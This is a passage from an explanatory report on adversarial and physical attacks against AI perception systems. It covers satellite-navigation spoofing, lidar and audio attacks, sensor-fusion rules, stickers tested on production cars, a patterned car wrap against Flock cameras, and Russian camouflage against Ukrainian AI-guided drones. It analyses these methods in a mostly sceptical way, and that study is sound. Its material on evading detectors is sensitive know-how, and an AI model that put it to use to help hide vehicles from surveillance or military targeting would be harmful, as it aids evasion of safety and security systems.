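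False satellite-navigation signals are a familiar example of a false measurement. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of very faint signals, which a nearby transmitter can imitate. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas demonstrated this on a small helicopter drone. The false signals made the hovering drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, though an enemy may still be able to jam them.

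This attack would not affect recognition of the truck. The drone's detector could correctly draw a box around it while the navigation system supplied the wrong coordinates, and a shell fired at those coordinates would miss. False positions could also prevent fusion software from matching the drone's detection with a radar image of the same truck, because the two would seem to be in different places.

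Zhang and colleagues mention devices that store a radar's pulses and send back altered copies, which can add noise or false objects anywhere in a SAR image. The attacker has to track the radar very accurately, but success would deceive analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues see no operational sense in using such equipment to add a pattern that fools only AI. A simpler method, already used in Ukraine, is to fly radar-reflecting decoy drones that both people and software can mistake for attack drones.

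Some attacks have to mislead both the sensor and the model. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. In 2019 Yulong Cao and colleagues used a laser to add false points to a lidar's output, hoping to make self-driving software report an obstacle that was not there. The model did not recognise blindly placed points as an object, but when the researchers computed where to put them, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. They tested the software on recorded data with simulated false points, so the result does not show how often the attack would work on a moving vehicle.

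More accurate false measurements are also harder for a defender to detect. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a laboratory attack on systems that infer what is happening around them from changes in radio signals. An earlier attack imitated only the frequency shift caused by movement, so a defender who inspected the raw signal could notice something wrong. The new attack used a metasurface to reproduce the raw signal itself from a recording. However, the team assumed that the attacker controlled the transmitter the victim was using and could therefore observe the effect of every adjustment. An ordinary device on a public Wi-Fi network might offer that opportunity, but a military radar uses its own transmitter.

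### When crude interference works better

Zhang and colleagues compared an adversarial attack with ordinary interference in a test on intercepted speech. They gave Mandarin recordings of 100 people to a program that identifies speakers by their voices. The adversarial attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018, adds noise too faint for listeners to notice.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
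|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

The most effective method was to reduce the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second in the recording. Even a reduction too small for a listener to notice made the program much less accurate. The program had probably learned from recordings made at a standard rate, so the altered ones differed from its training data. The defender can train the program on several rates or convert every recording to the lowest rate.

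The table shows crude interference beating the adversarial attack, but the comparison was unfair because the attack was designed for a different task. Carlini and Wagner designed it to make transcription software write down the wrong words, not to disguise the speaker. It can cause such transcription errors every time if the attacker has full access to the software. In the RAND team's example, people heard "we plan on retreating" while the transcription program wrote "continue forward". An attack designed to fool speaker identification might have done better.

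Access and radio noise were larger obstacles. The attack requires full knowledge of the software and does not work reliably when the sound is played through the air. When the RAND team sent recordings over a real radio, there was so much static that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. A newer method called FAKEBOB only requires querying the software and succeeded in 70 to 100% of trials through the air. Zhang and colleagues note that such trials typically place a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room.

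Crude methods have the disadvantage of being easier to detect. In a statistical comparison of the recordings, those with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate stood out from normal speech, while those with adversarial noise were much harder to distinguish. An enemy who needs to interfere only once may prefer static, but one who wants to mislead the listener for months without prompting a software change has more reason to compute adversarial noise. The test did not include encryption, which would prevent the listener from understanding the words at all.

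### How much protection several sensors give

A panel that fools a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver, so Zhang and colleagues argue that using several kinds of sensor would probably defeat attacks on any one of them. How well this works depends on the rule that combines the sensors' outputs.

Suppose a camera and two other sensors each detect the truck 90% of the time and give a false alarm at 5% of empty locations. A patch then cuts the camera's detection rate to 10% but does not affect the other two. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

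| Rule for reporting a target | Detection without patch | Detection with patch | False alarms at empty locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports it | 99.9% | 99.1% | 14% |
| At least two report it | 97% | 83% | 0.7% |
| All three report it | 73% | 8% | 0.01% |

If a report from one sensor is enough to count as a detection, the patch is almost useless, but analysts have to check false alarms at one empty location in seven. This rule also helps an enemy with decoys, because a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. If all three sensors must agree, false alarms almost vanish, but fooling the camera is enough to hide the truck. A majority vote falls between the two. An armed force that wants to limit false alarms may therefore choose a rule that makes an attack on a single sensor more likely to succeed.

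An attack can also fool more than one kind of sensor at once. In a 2021 paper, Yulong Cao and colleagues computed shapes for roadside objects such as traffic cones that changed both the camera image and the pattern of lidar points. In tests on recorded driving scenes, more than 90% of attacks hid the object from software that combined the two sensors. This is an exception to the 2022 claim by Zhang and colleagues that adversarial attacks are limited to a single kind of sensor.

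*CDUPatch* (2025) applies the idea to vehicles seen from drones. Colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so a coloured panel in the sun also forms a pattern of warm and cool areas. The team photographed printed colours with ordinary and thermal cameras, trained a small model to predict the thermal pattern from the colours, and then computed a single patch to fool detectors in both kinds of image. On the team's own drone images, the patch hid 69% of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible light and 74% in infrared. A patch computed without the thermal prediction hid 21% in infrared. Plain coloured patches hid no more than 11% of vehicles in either kind of image.

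The team also put a printed patch, 1.2 m wide, on the roofs of real cars and filmed them with drones that carried both cameras. They report that it worked at distances of about 10 to 100 m, even against detectors other than the one used to compute it. If so, it did better than the same-sized patches on the RAND Jeep. However, for real cars they give only example images and the ranges they describe as effective, not success rates, so it is unclear how often the patch failed within those ranges.

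A visible and a thermal camera on the same drone are also easy to attack together. They look at the same roof from the same angle, and sunlight heats some colours more than others, so a colour pattern can also appear in the thermal image. The thermal pattern should fade after dark or under heavy cloud. No such link exists between a camera image and a SAR image, so the truck's owner would need separate measures against each sensor, and these could interfere with one another. Corner reflectors might confuse the radar's classifier but would stand out in a photograph. Nobody has shown in flight that an adversarial attack works on SAR alone, so a combined attack on a camera and SAR is even further from practical use.

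### When fusion itself fails

Several sensors can also fail together without an attack. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 carried cameras, radar and lidar. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, report that the cameras did not detect the pedestrian until two seconds before impact, although investigators considered the road adequately lit. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed.

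The sensors' errors were not independent, although the calculation above assumes they are. A person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road was unusual input for more than one system. Military sensors could share a weakness in the same way if their models were trained on the same few vehicles in the same terrain. A truck with an odd load or a damaged body might then cause errors in both the camera's model and the radar's model, without any computed adversarial pattern.

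The car's sensors had supplied enough information to prevent the death, but its software used that information poorly. Zhang and colleagues infer that it did not really combine the sensors' data, but relied on whichever sensor had most recently detected something. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary, and discarded an object's history when the label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history, and according to the investigators the new version would have avoided the collision.

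A lasting record of each object would also help against the truck's panel if radar had found the truck before the drone arrived. The record is less useful when the sensors observe the area hours apart, because the truck may move in between. If a satellite passes over the wood in the morning and the drone in the afternoon, an empty clearing in the drone's video does not contradict the radar image.

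A small attack drone may have only a single camera, because many makers leave out other sensors to save weight and cost. If it loses its radio link, it also cannot receive radar data from elsewhere. When such a drone relies on onboard recognition software for its final approach and a pattern fools its camera, no other sensor can correct the error.

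## Deployed civilian systems and what real attackers choose

Most published attacks target models that researchers downloaded or trained themselves. In war, someone hiding a truck from image recognition would face a finished product, whose maker keeps the model secret and combines it with thresholds, trackers and other software. Armed forces rarely let outsiders test such products, so the nearest public substitutes are commercial systems, such as rental cars that read road signs.

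Civilian systems are easier to attack than military ones in some ways and harder in others. A road sign is flat, has a standard shape and faces the camera from a few tens of metres away, so it is easier to attack with a sticker than a truck seen from a drone. Researchers can also drive past it repeatedly and see on the dashboard whether the attack worked. But carmakers can train their models on far more footage of road signs than an army is likely to have of enemy trucks. Some companies also restrict testing. IPVM, which tests security equipment, has examined licence-plate readers from all the major competitors of Flock Safety, an American company, but according to one critic Flock would not let it obtain one of its readers.

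### Altered signs and four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They do not name them, to protect the manufacturers, but the four come from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

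The team printed stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The cars' software was secret, so they computed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, using three published methods. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. They tested each combination three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

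In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both with the same car, it hid the stop sign all three times.

| Attack method | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations in which it fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, the method behind the original stop-sign stickers | 19% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 90% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers. The laboratory results also did not predict which method would do best. FTE had the highest published rate and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these. RP2 had the lowest published rate but worked every time in one combination. Poor copying probably doesn't explain the low success rate, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, against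 the public detectors.

Three failures in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level, so the test provides little evidence about any single combination. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, but at 30 mph it takes less than four, which leaves far fewer frames in which the stickers could fail. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test.

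### What a car remembers

The cars' memory may have weakened some of the attacks. Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but those three cars stored the sign's position until they had passed it.

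Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car gets n independent looks at a sign, and an attack works on each look with probability p. Stickers meant to hide the sign must work every time, with probability pⁿ, while a fake sign has to work only once, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten looks, stickers that work on 90% of looks hide the sign in 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that works on only 10% of looks succeeds in 65%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some earlier attacks with apparent success rates of 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

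However, memory does not explain the road test results well. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Most of the failed attacks more likely failed because they transferred poorly from the public detectors to the cars' own models.

A military map that stores each vehicle's last known position would similarly counter the truck's panel, but only while the truck stays parked. The map would also help an enemy who uses decoys, because a single false detection could put a decoy on it.

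### Earlier tests on Teslas and other cars

Individual products had failed such tests before. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reverse-engineered the software of a Tesla Model S, then stuck three small markers on a road surface that made the car steer into the oncoming lane under Autopilot. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. Teslas from 2016 read the sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate, but a newer version of their camera did not make the mistake.

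*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) attacked a commercial sign reader without access to its internals. The attack used computed alterations to speed-limit signs, which consistently misled the system in real driving conditions. These results show that a finished product can be vulnerable even when its model is secret, but not how common the weakness is. According to Wang and colleagues, the earlier tests of hidden or fake signs on commercial cars each used one car model and tried each attack only once.

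### A wrapped Toyota and a surveillance camera

Flock's roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles so that police can search for them later. Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, spent about a year designing patterns to defeat such cameras. His program paints a pattern, runs a detector on it, adjusts the pattern if the detector still recognises the object, and tries again. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the program ran about 31 million such tests and that, by Swearingen's account, some patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

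In August 2026 Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said the wrap worked. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the vehicle but did not classify it as a car.

The attack looks less effective in Donut Media's video, described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). The camera was more than 90% confident that the bare Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen says that it saves a photograph only when its confidence exceeds 75%. The camera still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

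The team did not report testing a plain wrap over the same surfaces. Covering the windows hides one of the features that make a car recognizable, so plain vinyl might have worked as well. The failure of the body wrap also undermines a claim in Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, which infers from results on the 11 open-source detectors that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, police body cameras and face-recognition products.

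Attackers also face cameras that photograph the same vehicle repeatedly. Hackers copied the storage of a Flock camera and gave the files to journalists. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that the camera can produce dozens of images of a single passing vehicle. Its software also looks for licence plates, so a car that the vehicle detector misses might still be detected through its plate.

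Other researchers attack the plate itself. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a plate readable to people but interferes with the software that reads it. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) designed a printed border for the plate that attacks an open-source reader. They had full knowledge of that reader, but a driver would not have full knowledge of Flock's.

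### Knocking down the stop sign

Even an attack that works may not be worth the trouble. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* gives the example of an attacker who wants to make driverless cars crash at a junction. Designing a subtle sticker to fool the cars takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the model they use. Knocking over the stop sign or covering it with a bag requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Wind also knocks over signs, so designers of driverless cars have to plan for missing ones anyway.

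The argument's strength depends on what limits the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would have to attack with changes too small for people to notice. They found none, but did find attackers with looser limits. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get it past copyright-detection software without spoiling it for their viewers, so they crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can make an image from scratch as long as the advertisement is readable.

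The truck's owner is in much the same position as the illegal streamer. The truck has to remain usable, but its panel can be as garish as the owner likes. Gilmer's objection to imperceptible changes therefore does not apply, although the objection about easier methods still does. A parked truck can be hidden under a net or trees. A truck on an open road has fewer options, and shooting at the drone would reveal to the enemy that something is there. A computed pattern would be most useful on an open road, provided nobody is watching the video.

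Eykholt and colleagues found a similar problem in a paper on hospital records. In that paper's attack, a member of staff looks at a patient's file without permission and hides this from a detector by making other, innocent-looking requests. Even the version that assumes the attacker has limited knowledge requires them to know roughly 24,700 of the week's record requests, whereas a doctor would see perhaps 140. Someone in the IT department might know the rest, but that person could bypass the detector altogether.

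The campaign against Flock's surveillance cameras shows which methods people choose when they have a real grievance. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites reports of vandalism in at least 36 US states. People have sawn down cameras, painted them and shot at them, and a man in Minnesota blocks one by holding up a sign on a roof rake. Lobbying also works. At least 100 cities have switched off such cameras or cancelled their contracts, according to the campaign group DeFlock.

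However, most of these people want to stop the camera from recording anyone, and they do not mind if the police notice. A pattern hides only one vehicle, and the operator still believes the camera works. The truck's owner might value that, because an enemy who loses a drone can send another, but one who believes there is no truck has no reason to.

### What attackers do in practice

Evidence from computer security also suggests that attackers prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. In a 2023 talk on the paper, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and finding no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

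They also studied a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that attackers had used for decades. The sample could not include the most successful attacks, because the detector would have confidently labeled those pages harmless and the experts would never have seen them.

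A 2021 contest gives some idea of how far attackers can get with ordinary expertise. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Research papers usually count only queries, so they leave out much of the human time an attack takes.

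An attacker can produce adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. Swearingen's program also learned by trial and error. The finding about gradients therefore covers only one way of finding a pattern.

### Why the records may be empty

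The search of the AI Incident Database is now about four years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no newer search. Another public catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, does include a case in which a man physically deceived a face-recognition service. He defrauded California's unemployment office with forged driving licences that showed him in wigs. The software correctly matched his selfies to the forged licences, so he did not need an adversarial pattern.

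An attack that hides something may also leave no evidence. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a Flock camera saves no photograph of a car it fails to recognise, including one hidden by a successful wrap. Fake detections are more visible, but operators may mistake them for ordinary errors. Anderson cites a Californian police department that found misread plates in 71% of the alerts it received from Flock. Officers who see that many errors would have little reason to suspect a sticker. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty at the end of their talk, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

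Criminals may also lack a reason to try. A car thief can fit stolen plates for almost nothing, and fooling the stop-sign reader in a stranger's car earns no money. A state at war has more to gain and can pay engineers to work on the problem for months. It can also capture equipment. The hackers who took the Flock camera found a key in its storage that let them watch footage of thousands of passing vehicles, although they could not decrypt much of the most sensitive data. An army that recovered a working detector from a crashed drone could test patterns on it indefinitely without the owner noticing.

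A state can also spread the cost of this work over many vehicles. If a pattern costs $2 million to develop and $500 per vehicle to print, protecting one truck would cost just over $2 million, but protecting 2,000 would cost $1,500 each. That might compete with other kinds of camouflage, but the same budget would also buy many nets, so cost alone does not make the pattern the better choice.

Wide use would also expose the pattern to the enemy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who can collect examples of an attack can train a new model on them. Swearingen keeps his most effective patterns off the internet for this reason, according to Fast Company Middle East. An army could not keep a pattern secret after printing it on 2,000 trucks that enemy drones photograph every day. Spreading the development cost over more trucks would therefore let the enemy gather enough pictures to retrain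 its detector sooner.

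## What the war in Ukraine shows

Since 2023, Russian forces have repeatedly changed the appearance of valuable equipment in ways observers link to machine vision. They laid tyres on bombers, repainted some Black Sea Fleet warships and, in 2026, painted supply trucks in bold black-and-white patterns. These cases are closer than any laboratory test to using an attack in the field against an unfamiliar model, because Ukraine was attacking with real weapons whose software the Russians presumably did not have. However, the public evidence is mostly photographs and opinions, and nobody has publicly shown that Russia optimised any of these disguises against an image-recognition model.

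### Tyres on the bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres spread over its wings and fuselage. Later pictures show tyres on Tu-160 bombers and on a Su-34 strike aircraft. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times, so some observers thought the tyres were crude armour.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues instead that the tyres are meant to stop missiles from recognising the aircraft. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine began firing a version of its Neptune missile at targets on land. The missile reportedly has a seeker that forms an infrared image, and seekers of this kind compare the image with a stored library of targets. Tyres might spoil the match by breaking up the aircraft's outline, even in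 infrared, since rubber warms and cools differently from a metal wing.

The most quoted support comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Moore said in September 2024 that "a lot of computer-vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone reported this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but the passage in the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), does not mention Russia, a test or a missile that had missed. Moore used the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" in arguing that military users should be able to retrain models quickly.

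A few months earlier, Moore and a colleague, Michael Foster, had discussed the Russian bombers in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Foster said the Russians were "presumably" trying to defeat AI, and Moore called it the best example of the problem. These two well-informed officials found the explanation plausible, but neither claimed to know what the Russians intended or whether the tyres had worked.

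The example also mixes two kinds of software. A seeker that compares an infrared view with stored pictures does not have to contain a trained model, but Moore was talking about models that learn from labelled images. Tyres could interfere with both, but a failure in one would not prove a failure in the other. A missile also does not need to recognise a parked bomber if it has accurate enough coordinates for the aircraft.

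### Striped trucks on the supply roads

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted black and white began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels. On some trucks, the painters may simply have brushed white over the standard dark green.

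The trucks had become much more dangerous to drive because Ukraine was using cheap drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that analysts assessed 130 such strikes in May, after a rise that began in January. Russian military bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the guidance of these drones, particularly the American-made Hornet.

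Commentators called the paint "dazzle", after the geometric patterns that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Those patterns made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's range and course, rather than hiding the ship. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* summarises an objection from the trade publication Defense Express that recognition software does not measure range and movement as naval gunners did. That is a good reason not to cite the ships as evidence that the paint works on trucks, though stripes might still fool a detector in some other way.

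### What the Hornet recognises and who decides

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone with a 2 m wingspan that carries 4.5 kg of payload and costs about $6,000. Its maker is Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that commanders divide a road into sections, assign each section to a unit, and send drones there "in hunting mode" with a list of preferred targets. According to a Russian blogger, the drones usually fly about 200 m above the road. Videos from Ukrainian units show a red box appearing around a truck before the drone dives at it.

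A red box around a target can mean that the drone is tracking it or that the drone has recognised it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that store the image of a target and follow it when it moves, but still need a person to pick the target out. A drone with true recognition can find a truck that nobody has pointed out to it. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 report published by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the same institute says the Hornet can do this even without a link to its pilot. He adds that the precise role of AI remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on that role.

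The Azov officer's account agrees with Barros's. The software can identify a type of target and attack it without the operator, but Azov's policy is that the operator decides. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a September article from the defence publisher Janes, reports that most Hornet strikes over the previous three months had used AI guidance and targeting. This does not show how many targets the software found first, or how often an operator overruled it.

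Paint could have a different effect at each stage of an attack.

| Stage | Reported role of the software | Possible effect of unfamiliar paint |
|---|---|---|
| Search along the road | Finds vehicles and marks them | The truck may get no box |
| Choice of target | Suggests targets to the operator, or chooses if the drone is operating alone | An operator watching the video may notice the truck sooner |
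| Final dive | Follows the chosen vehicle | Probably little, and strong contrast may make the truck easier to follow |

Paint is therefore most likely to save the truck during the search, and Newdick also assumes the painters had this stage in mind. By the time the drone dives, it already has a target to follow. At its reported speed of 200 km/h, it covers the last 500 m in nine seconds.

During the search, the stripes may be too small for the drone's camera to distinguish. From a height of 200 m, each pixel of the wide-angle camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated would cover about 0.28 m of ground. An 8 m truck would be about 29 pixels long, and a 30 cm stripe would be roughly one pixel wide. Much of the pattern would blur, making the truck look more grey than striped. A longer lens would keep the stripes distinct, but the Hornet's makers have not published its camera specifications.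 So if the paint does work, the change of colour may matter as much as the pattern.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

The argument for the paint is that it makes the trucks look different from those in the detector's training images. For Russian trucks, the obvious cues would include forest green and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dazzle patterns would affect the detector's performance if its training images contained none. Todd Humphreys, whose team at the University of Texas once misled a drone with false navigation signals, similarly said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution".

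De Cubber also explained why military detectors may be especially sensitive to such changes. Their designers have to keep the range of targets narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not also detect school buses. A detector that accepted anything shaped like a truck would be easy to build, but it would be dangerous to use on a road with civilian traffic. One that relies on army green and military markings is safer for civilians but easier to defeat with paint. Designers could reduce this conflict by training the software to look for other military features, such as the shape of the cab or the cargo bed, provided the camera can see them.

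Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only for a short time. People can easily recognise dazzle-painted vehicles, but the model would need retraining on thousands of images of them. The Russians could then change the pattern, and the model would need retraining again. This would favour the Russians, because repainting takes only a day and some paint.

But developers could generate the thousands of images by computer instead of photographing real trucks. Newdick points out that they can train such models quickly in a digital environment. They could cover a computer model of a Ural with thousands of random patterns and teach the detector that all of them are trucks. A detector trained that way would have to rely more on shape, and might then recognise trucks in patterns it had never seen. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to deal with an endless supply of new designs. If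 this training works well, one round of it would also weaken many future patterns, and the contest would not go round in a circle as Humphreys describes.

No public evidence yet shows a full cycle of camouflage, retraining and new camouflage. The swirling design, which RFE/RL suggested might be a sign of patterns evolving, appeared within days of the other design, far too soon to be a response to a retrained model. Newdick's article of 1 June already showed both. Brave1 said that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting, but would not give specifics. In July, *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, repeated the argument about training data and added that remote operators still flew the drones. It did not report a hit on a painted truck or a retrained model.

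### People, heat and a new enemy uniform

People notice a striped truck far more easily than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. If an operator is watching a drone's video, the paint probably puts the truck at greater risk.

Both RFE/RL and the Azov officer describe letting one operator fly several drones at once as an advantage of the AI. Someone with six video feeds cannot study each of them and will tend to look where the software has drawn a box, so a truck without a box may go unnoticed even if its paint is easy to see. The paint should therefore become more useful as each operator takes on more drones, and most useful against a drone that has lost its link to the operator and is choosing targets alone.

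A second difficulty is that the paint may not work against infrared sensors. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, argues in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), also a France 24 report, that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal sensors. These sensors detect the engine's heat, which the paint does not hide. Defense Express says that paint would not affect thermal sensors at all, but this is too strong, since black and white stripes could form a faint thermal pattern on a sunny day, by the same effect that *CDUPatch* uses. How far the objection applies also depends on the drone. Janes describes the Hornet's tracking system as optical, and the public descriptions do not establish whether its recognition software uses thermal images.

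The paint could also make the trucks easier for Ukraine to identify. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped Ural truck, so Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the pattern and treat it as hostile. Models easily learn such rare and distinctive marks. If Ukraine did this, the Russians would have to repaint every truck they had meant to protect.

Marijan warns that a detector trained too heavily on one pattern may also flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design printed on a building. On roads behind the front that civilians and soldiers share, that mistake could kill civilians if no person checked the target. The Russians could also exploit it by painting stripes on wrecks or sheets of plywood, which would cost them almost nothing.

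Some Russian commentators were unimpressed from the start. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the Telegram channel Two Majors joked that the paint would help only if the truck drove in a herd of zebras. The channel reported that the chatbots Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily identified a truck in the new colours and even noticed that it was camouflaged. This is the nearest thing to a public test, but the chatbots' task was very different from the drone's. A chatbot runs on large computers and examines a picture someone has chosen, while the drone's detector has to find the truck in video of miles of countryside using a small onboard processor. The test does suggest that the paint leaves plenty of evidence of a truck in the image, which a better detector could use.

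### Unfamiliar patterns and computed ones

If stripes on a truck cause a Hornet's detector to miss it, the truck is an adversarial example, even if nobody calculated the pattern. Painting a truck to look unlike the training images requires only a guess about those images, whereas computing a pattern requires a detector to compute it on and a way to apply it accurately to the truck.

Experimental results differ on how much computing a pattern adds to its effect. In the toy-car test by Lou and colleagues, strange paint alone seemed to do little, whereas in Woo and Lee's digital test a random roof panel accounted for most of the effect. An improvised pattern may therefore have anywhere from almost none to most of the effect of a computed one, depending on the detector and how much of the vehicle it covers. The laboratory results cannot show where the truck's zebra stripes fall in that range.

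The public reports contain no evidence that the pattern was computed. The bloggers who announced the paint spoke of breaking up the truck's silhouette, and Newdick describes the schemes as improvised. The designs also vary from truck to truck, which fits improvisation better than a single optimised pattern. Appearance alone is weak evidence, though, because the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed for a stop sign were also black and white.

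A Russian document describing the method, or the same intricate pattern repeated exactly on many vehicles, would be better evidence that the patterns were computed. Proof that Russian engineers had extracted the Hornet's recognition model would also make a computed pattern much more likely, because they could use the model's parameters to make a white-box attack. They have had the opportunity to extract it, since volunteers from a Russian organisation that trains drone operators obtained a downed Hornet. The volunteers wrote a 100-page report on its components, which identifies the Qualcomm processors that run its AI. The published findings cover the drone's hardware and radio, but not the parameters of its recognition model.

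Without them, the Russians could still try different paint schemes and see which trucks survive, but this would be very slow. Suppose drones hit 10% of ordinary trucks in a month and a good pattern halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the Russians would need to follow about 430 trucks with the pattern and 430 without it for a month. Bill Swearingen's program could run millions of tests on a computer, while an army that learned only from its losses might test a few patterns in a summer, during which the drone's software could change several times.

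### Decoys that fool people as well

Ordinary deception is better documented in this war than adversarial attacks on image recognition. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector, which sends them back towards the radar, so a small, cheap drone can return an echo like that of an armed Shahed. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites reports that decoys have made up half of the drones in such attacks.

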